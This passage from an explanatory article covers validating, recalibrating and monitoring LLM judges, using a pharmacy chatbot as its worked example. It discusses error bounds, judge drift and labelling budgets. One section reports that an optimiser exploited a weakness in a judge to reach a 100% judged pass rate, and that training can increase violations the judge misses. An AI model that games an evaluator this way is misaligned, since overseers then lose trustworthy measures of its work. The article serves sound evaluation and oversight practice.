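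The method needs a confidence score for each verdict and a labelled reference set. It starts with a very strict cut-off, keeps only the most confident verdicts, and counts how many disagree with the human labels. From that count it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the cut-off step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the target. Here is how that might look for the pharmacy, with a target of at most 5% disagreement and invented counts:

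| Verdicts kept, out of 400 | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 320 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 340 | 12 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| 400 | 22 | 5.5% | 7.3% |

The pharmacy would keep 320 verdicts, or 80%, and escalate the other 20%. Keeping 340 might not be safe, because the true error rate could be above 5% even though the observed rate is 3.5%.

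The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, as long as disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. Poor scores only reduce the number of verdicts the judge keeps. Jung and colleagues found that the confidence models state when asked is too high, and so are the probabilities they assign to their answers. Their alternative, called Simulated Annotators, runs the judge several times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and averages the probabilities, so confidence is low when the runs disagree. For GPT-4 Turbo judging summaries, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 20 points to 4.

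In the main experiment, a small model judged pairs of summaries first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to a stronger model, and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. With 500 labelled examples and a target of 90% agreement with human labels, the system gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the guaranteed 90%. GPT-4 Turbo alone, with a cut-off based on the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper bound on that rate, gave verdicts on slightly more pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, the system gave verdicts on 79.1% of the pairs.

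These models are old, and newer judges might keep more verdicts, but the guarantee has the same limits whichever model is used. It covers the average agreement between the kept verdicts and the majority human label, for outputs from the same source as the reference set. It doesn't cover any particular verdict, or the outputs on which the system gives no verdict. An unlucky reference set can also give a cut-off that is too low, and the chance of this was set at 10% in these experiments.

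It also treats both kinds of mistake alike, which is a problem when violations are rare. The pharmacy's verdicts could meet the 5% target even if most of the missed violations remained among the confident clearances. To limit misses, the pharmacy should set a separate cut-off for cleared answers. Guaranteeing that fewer than 1% of confidently cleared answers are violations would require at least 230 confident clearances in the reference set, with no misses among them.

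Sending 2,000 of 10,000 answers to people would cost about $18,300. Checking all 1,350 flagged answers instead would cost about $12,400 and remove every false alarm, but none of the misses. Neither is a good way to certify the violation rate. After people had labelled the 2,000 answers, up to 5% of the other 8,000 verdicts could still be wrong, which could shift the overall rate by up to 4 points. PPI++ gives a margin of 2 points with only 400 labels.

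*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also estimates when a judge will match human experts, but uses the estimates to select and weight several judges for each output. It counts a judge's score as reliable if the score is within a tolerance of the expert's, and chooses the tolerance that gives the highest correlation with experts on validation data. This may improve rankings, but it gives no upper limit on how often the final score is wrong.

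### What a published validation accepted

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, offer a typical example of how researchers justify a judge. Their benchmark tests how well AI agents remember what they did in long tasks such as browsing websites or fixing software. The judge, Qwen3-32B, compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers, 50 from each of six areas, and settled disagreements by majority vote:

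| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: correct | 190 | 15 | 205 |
| Human label: incorrect | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Total | 197 | 103 | 300 |

The judge agreed with people on 92.67% of the answers, which the paper describes as "reliable alignment with human judgment". The 95% interval runs from about 89% to 95%. The table also gives a kappa of 0.83 and shows that the judge recognised about 93% of both correct and incorrect answers. It understated the share of correct answers by 2.7 points. The paper doesn't report how often the people agreed with each other, although each answer had at least two labels, enough to calculate this.

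All 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so the description is fair for that model's answers, though the sample may not be representative even of those. The judge accepted 65.7% of the 300 answers but 72.3% of GPT-5.2's answers in the full benchmark, a gap somewhat larger than chance would normally produce. Taking 50 answers from each area, regardless of the area's size, may explain part of the gap.

The paper's main result compares memory systems on answers outside the validation sample. All the systems run on Qwen3-32B, the same model as the judge. The researchers' own system scored 57.2% and the next best scored 46.1%, a gap of 11.1 points. With 92.67% agreement, the gap would have to be nearly 15 points to guarantee the order in the worst case, so agreement alone doesn't show that the researchers' system is better. But for the two systems to be equally good, the judge would have to accept about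 28% of the wrong answers from the researchers' system, compared with 7% in the validation sample. That seems unlikely, and any bias toward Qwen's writing should help all the systems about equally. The lead is therefore believable, though no human labels on these systems' answers confirm it.

The order of the next three systems is much less certain, because they scored 46.1%, 46.1% and 44.8%. If the judge's error rates differed slightly between them, their order could change. Zhao and colleagues argue that rankings don't depend much on the judge, because four other models agreed with Qwen3-32B on 84.7% to 92.8% of the same 300 answers. This agreement is weak evidence for the order of systems about a point apart, particularly as the other models also graded only GPT-5.2's answers. Labelling 50 answers from each leading system would have checked the main result more directly than labelling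 300 from a model outside the comparison.

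## Repeating the check when models, data or the judge change

The pharmacy used its 400 labels to measure the sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) of one judge model, with one prompt, on one chatbot's answers to the questions users were asking at the time. If any of these changes, the figures may still hold, but they haven't been checked for the new setup.

Researchers call the resulting loss of agreement judge drift, but they use the term differently. *PromptOps* (2026) uses it for a fixed judge that stops matching people because the users, the policies or the mix of cases have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses it for a change in the judge itself, such as when a provider updates a hosted model unannounced. The pharmacy can detect a changed judge with its old labels, but it needs new labels to detect a change in the answers.

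### One rise in flags, two explanations

Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 90% and nobody notices. The true violation rate is still 10% and the sensitivity is still 90%, so the judge flags 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of answers. The pharmacy applies its old Rogan-Gladen correction:

(0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.85 = 15.3%

The 95% interval, 12.4% to 18.2%, excludes the true rate. With the old labels, PPI would give 14.5% and PPI++ 12.8%. These results don't reveal the error, because the old judge would flag 18% if violations had risen to 15.3%. The pharmacy might spend weeks trying to fix a chatbot that hasn't changed.

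The share of items a judge flags can stay the same even when the judge becomes less accurate. If specificity fell to 90% while the true violation rate fell to 4.4%, the judge would still flag 13.5% of items.

When the share of flagged answers jumps, the pharmacy can label 30 of them, which costs $275 at $9.17 a label, to check whether violations rose or the judge's specificity fell. About 23 of the 30 would be violations if the violation rate had risen to 15.3%, but only about 15 would be if specificity had fallen to 90%. Once the pharmacy has measured the new specificity, it can use the correction again to estimate the violation rate: (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 10%.

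### Changes in the answers

A new base rate is the easiest change to handle. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* showed that Rogan-Gladen still works if the judge's error rates stay the same, while PPI needs labels from the new batch. But the base rate seldom changes alone. A flu season brings more questions about doses, but also more questions from parents about their children, and the judge's error rates may be different on those.

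A new chatbot may still break the rule in 10% of its answers, but in ways that are harder to see, so that the judge's sensitivity drops to 60%. The judge would then flag 10.5% of answers, which the old correction would turn into an estimated violation rate of 6.5%. The pharmacy would wrongly announce that violations had fallen by a third. Labelling a random 100 cleared answers would reveal the problem, because four or five would be violations, while the pharmacy would expect one at most from the old error rates. Labelling flagged answers wouldn't help, because 57% would be violations, close to the 55% the pharmacy would expect. The pharmacy should therefore label cleared answers whenever it changes the chatbot, especially if the new one comes from the judge's own model family, which the judge may favour.

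A new domain or language can change both error rates. Norman and colleagues found four judges that agreed with people on 84% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the agreement rates of the same four were very different:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 79% |
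| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |

Nobody could have predicted the second column from the first. A general sample can also miss a failure in a small group. If the pharmacy starts answering in Spanish and 5% of its traffic is Spanish, 400 random labels will include about 20 Spanish answers and perhaps two violations. The new language needs its own reference set, labelled by people who speak it.

### What the judge has to be shown

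The judge can't detect some mistakes from the text it receives. The pharmacy's judge receives only the latest question and answer. Suppose a new chatbot uses the whole conversation, and a user who proposed two tablets every four hours gets the reply "Yes, what you suggested earlier is fine." The judge can't detect that this reply approves a dose.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much such missing material matters. They gave the same judge the same answers with and without the material the answers were supposed to respect, such as retrieved passages. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about the price of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. Given only the reply, the judge found no error in any of three runs. Given the passages too, it pointed out that one of them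 contained a price range per square foot.

Three judges checked 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, little better than chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did no better than the others without the document. The document helped much less on a set of long texts with summaries, where it raised balanced accuracy from 0.689 to 0.700.

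Giving the judge extra material can also make it less accurate. On news summaries, providing the original article raised balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, but adding a correct human-written summary alongside the article lowered it to 0.618. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge compared the two summaries and rejected true sentences that the human-written one left out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. A plausible but unrelated document raised false alarms by 69%.

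The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance. The news-summary results also depend on how accurately a language model matched the judge's complaints to the errors people had marked. For the 1,100 claims, the researchers compared verdicts directly with human labels. That result supports measuring the judge again if the pharmacy's chatbot gains access to something new, such as earlier messages or a patient's prescription. The judge and the labellers should be given the same information.

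### Changes in the judge

If a provider updates the judge, the pharmacy can run the new version on its 400 labelled answers. The old version flagged 18 of the 360 clean answers. If the new version flags 36, the difference must come from the judge, because the answers are the same. This check needs no new labels, and the verdicts cost about $49.

Li tested a continuous form of this check, in which the current judge re-scored one item from a fixed set of 200 human-labelled items after every five live items. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge changed average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. With only 50 labelled items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A real unannounced update might be subtler than a switch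 from a Pro model to a Flash one.

Individual scores also changed more than the averages did. Depending on the criterion, the two models gave the same score to only 63% to 84% of items. A team that acts on individual verdicts should compare verdicts item by item, even if the average has barely moved.

Editing the judge's prompt can change its scores more than switching to a new model does. When Li told the same model to grade strictly, its average scores fell by up to 0.15 for assistant answers and 0.23 for summaries. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge overstated the share of correct answers to competition maths problems by 14 percentage points with a strict instruction and by 29 with a lenient one.

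Even the order of the output fields may matter. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried six versions of a prompt for judging code quality. Rewriting the rubric left exact agreement with the reference labels at 43% to 46%, and asking for the reason before the score raised it to 52%. That is agreement on only three more of the 54 items than with the first version, and according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), people labelled just 15 of the 54 and a model labelled the rest. The result is too weak to recommend one order over the other, but it is a reason to test every edited prompt on the 400 answers as if it were a new judge, even if the edit only swaps "reason" and "violation" in the pharmacy's prompt.

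### Selecting or training outputs on the judge's verdicts

Unlike the changes discussed so far, selecting outputs by the judge's scores is directly related to the judge's mistakes, because a team that keeps the outputs its judge scores highly also keeps the ones it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose the pharmacy regenerates every flagged answer until the judge clears it. If new attempts resemble the old ones, about 1.2% of the answers that reach users will be violations, down from 10%, since 100 of every 8,650 answers the judge cleared before were violations. But the judge would flag none of the answers that reach users, so its sensitivity on them would be 0%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would then give a violation rate of −5.9%, which is impossible.

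Training can do more damage because it changes what the chatbot writes. The judge's 94.5% agreement rate meant that it was wrong on 5.5% of answers, so its bias could be at most 5.5 points, but that limit applied only to the answers the chatbot was writing at the time. Suppose the pharmacy rewards the chatbot for pleasing users and for passing the judge, and users like being told a dose. A violation that the judge misses then earns both rewards, so training can make such violations more common. If they grew from 1% of answers to 12%, the judge would understate the true violation rate by up to 12 points, more than twice the old limit.

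In Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an optimiser repeatedly revised an AI system for analysing contracts, using a judge's verdicts on 47 cases as its target. The judged pass rate reached 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean baseline. The optimiser found a weakness in the judge without being pointed to one, because exploiting it was easier than improving the analysis. This is one small test suite, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found inflated scores without any training, by picking the best of 16 programs by judge score and then running unit tests. The inflation appeared with judges from several model families, and its size and direction depended on whether the instruction was strict or lenient.

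Choosing between versions of a chatbot has a similar effect. Say the pharmacy compares ten versions whose true violation rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's bias also varies between them by 1 point. The version with the fewest flags will on average look 2.2 points better than the typical version but be only 1.1 points better, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). Grading more answers won't close this gap, because it comes from the judge's bias and not from sampling. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges are less accurate at picking the one sound result from a group than at comparing it with a single flawed one. If a judge gets each comparison right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank the best answer above all five rivals only 59% of the time.

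Feedback from a judge can make outputs worse. Kumar and colleagues had two models revise their own answers and used a program to count how many of the required constraints the answers met. The original answers met 84% of the constraints. Revised answers met 70% after feedback from a judge that saw only the answers, and 88% after feedback from a judge that also saw the instructions. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, their answers met 87%.

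The only reliable check after selection or training is human labels on the resulting outputs. The team has to keep those labels away from the optimiser, or they will become another target.

### How many labels reveal the fall in specificity

If the pharmacy doesn't know what to look for, it has to rely on fresh random labels, and only the clean answers among them carry information about specificity. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs this many:

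[(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150 clean answers

Since 90% of answers are clean, that takes about 166 labels. But this calculation treats the old 95% as exact, when it is an estimate from 360 answers. Allowing for the error in that estimate takes about 330 clean answers, or 370 labels, which cost $3,400. A fall in sensitivity is harder to detect. Even if the old sensitivity were known exactly, detecting a drop from 90% to 80% would take about 69 violations, or 690 labels on randomly chosen answers.

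Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent weekly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of raising at least one. Li found that the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on the other, although nothing had changed. Li's method uses a sequential test, which stays valid however often the results are checked, and raised a false alarm in about 3% of such streams. A simpler option is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% risk among them.

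### A routine for fresh labels

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitored a judge during a five-week experiment. The judge checked short texts that explain why the service recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rated each of about 300 new explanations, and their majority verdict served as the correct label. The sample included explanations that the judge had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and it gave extra weight to new titles.

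An alert would go off if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater. The rubric would then be retuned, but a person had to approve the new version, and Netflix kept the old one in case it had to revert. No alert occurred, so this process has not been tested in live use.

The alert rule adapts to difficult weeks, but it can depend on as few as three raters. If they catch 95%, 96% and 97% of the bad explanations, the judge has to catch 94%. If they catch 92%, 96% and 100%, the average is the same but the judge has to catch only 88%, so a judge that caught 90% would fail in the first week and pass in the second. Reading the sample also revealed problems that didn't show up in the scores, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. When a problem like this recurred, experts rewrote the guidelines for both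 the raters and the judge.

The pharmacy could manage with a smaller monthly routine:

1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and store them with the 400 labelled answers and the judge's verdicts on them.
2. Run the judge on the 400 again before each report and after any update or edit.
3. Label 100 new random answers, which costs $917. Four months of these are enough to detect the 5-point fall in specificity.
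4. If the share of flags moves by more than 1 point, label 30 flagged answers. If the chatbot has changed, label 100 cleared ones.
5. Revalidate with 400 new labels if any of these checks fails, if the chatbot gets a new model, language or source of information, or if anyone has used the judge's verdicts to select or train it.

Until the revalidation is complete, the pharmacy should report only results from its human labels. It may not need to replace the judge afterwards. With specificity at 90% and 400 new labels, PPI++ would still estimate the violation rate to within 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 before.

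### Extra labels where judges disagree

A second judge can point people to the answers that the first has probably got wrong. Suppose each judge is wrong on 550 of the 10,000 answers, and both are wrong on 250 of them. They disagree on 600 answers, and the first judge is wrong on half of those. The pharmacy has 400 labels to spend on measuring the first judge's error rate:

| Labels on disagreements | Labels on other answers | Mistakes found | Random labels needed for the same precision |
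|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (a random draw) | 376 | 22 | 400 |
| 66 | 334 | 42 | about 630 |
| 200 | 200 | 105 | about 440 |

Labelling 200 disagreements finds the most mistakes, which helps improve the prompt. It adds little precision, though, because the mistakes both judges make are among the other 9,400 answers, which then get fewer labels. When the pharmacy weights the labels in the last row, each labelled disagreement counts for 3 answers and each other label for 47.

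Adaptive collection changes the sampling as labels arrive. Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, can use it to concentrate votes on closely matched models. Votes are still scarce, and in October 2026 the top model on its mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Averaging adaptively collected votes can distort a ranking, because the pairs sampled most often have the most influence.

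*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment. It adds a judge's predictions on prompts without votes and uses the human votes to remove the judge's bias, much as PPI++ does. In synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

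They also prove that some random sampling has to continue as long as the judge is imperfect. A better judge reduces the amount needed, but if the platform stopped sampling a pair of models, it could not correct the judge's errors on that pair. Their method allows for changes in which answers people label, but it assumes that the prompts keep coming from the same population. The pharmacy would still need its 100 random labels a month to notice changes in what users ask.
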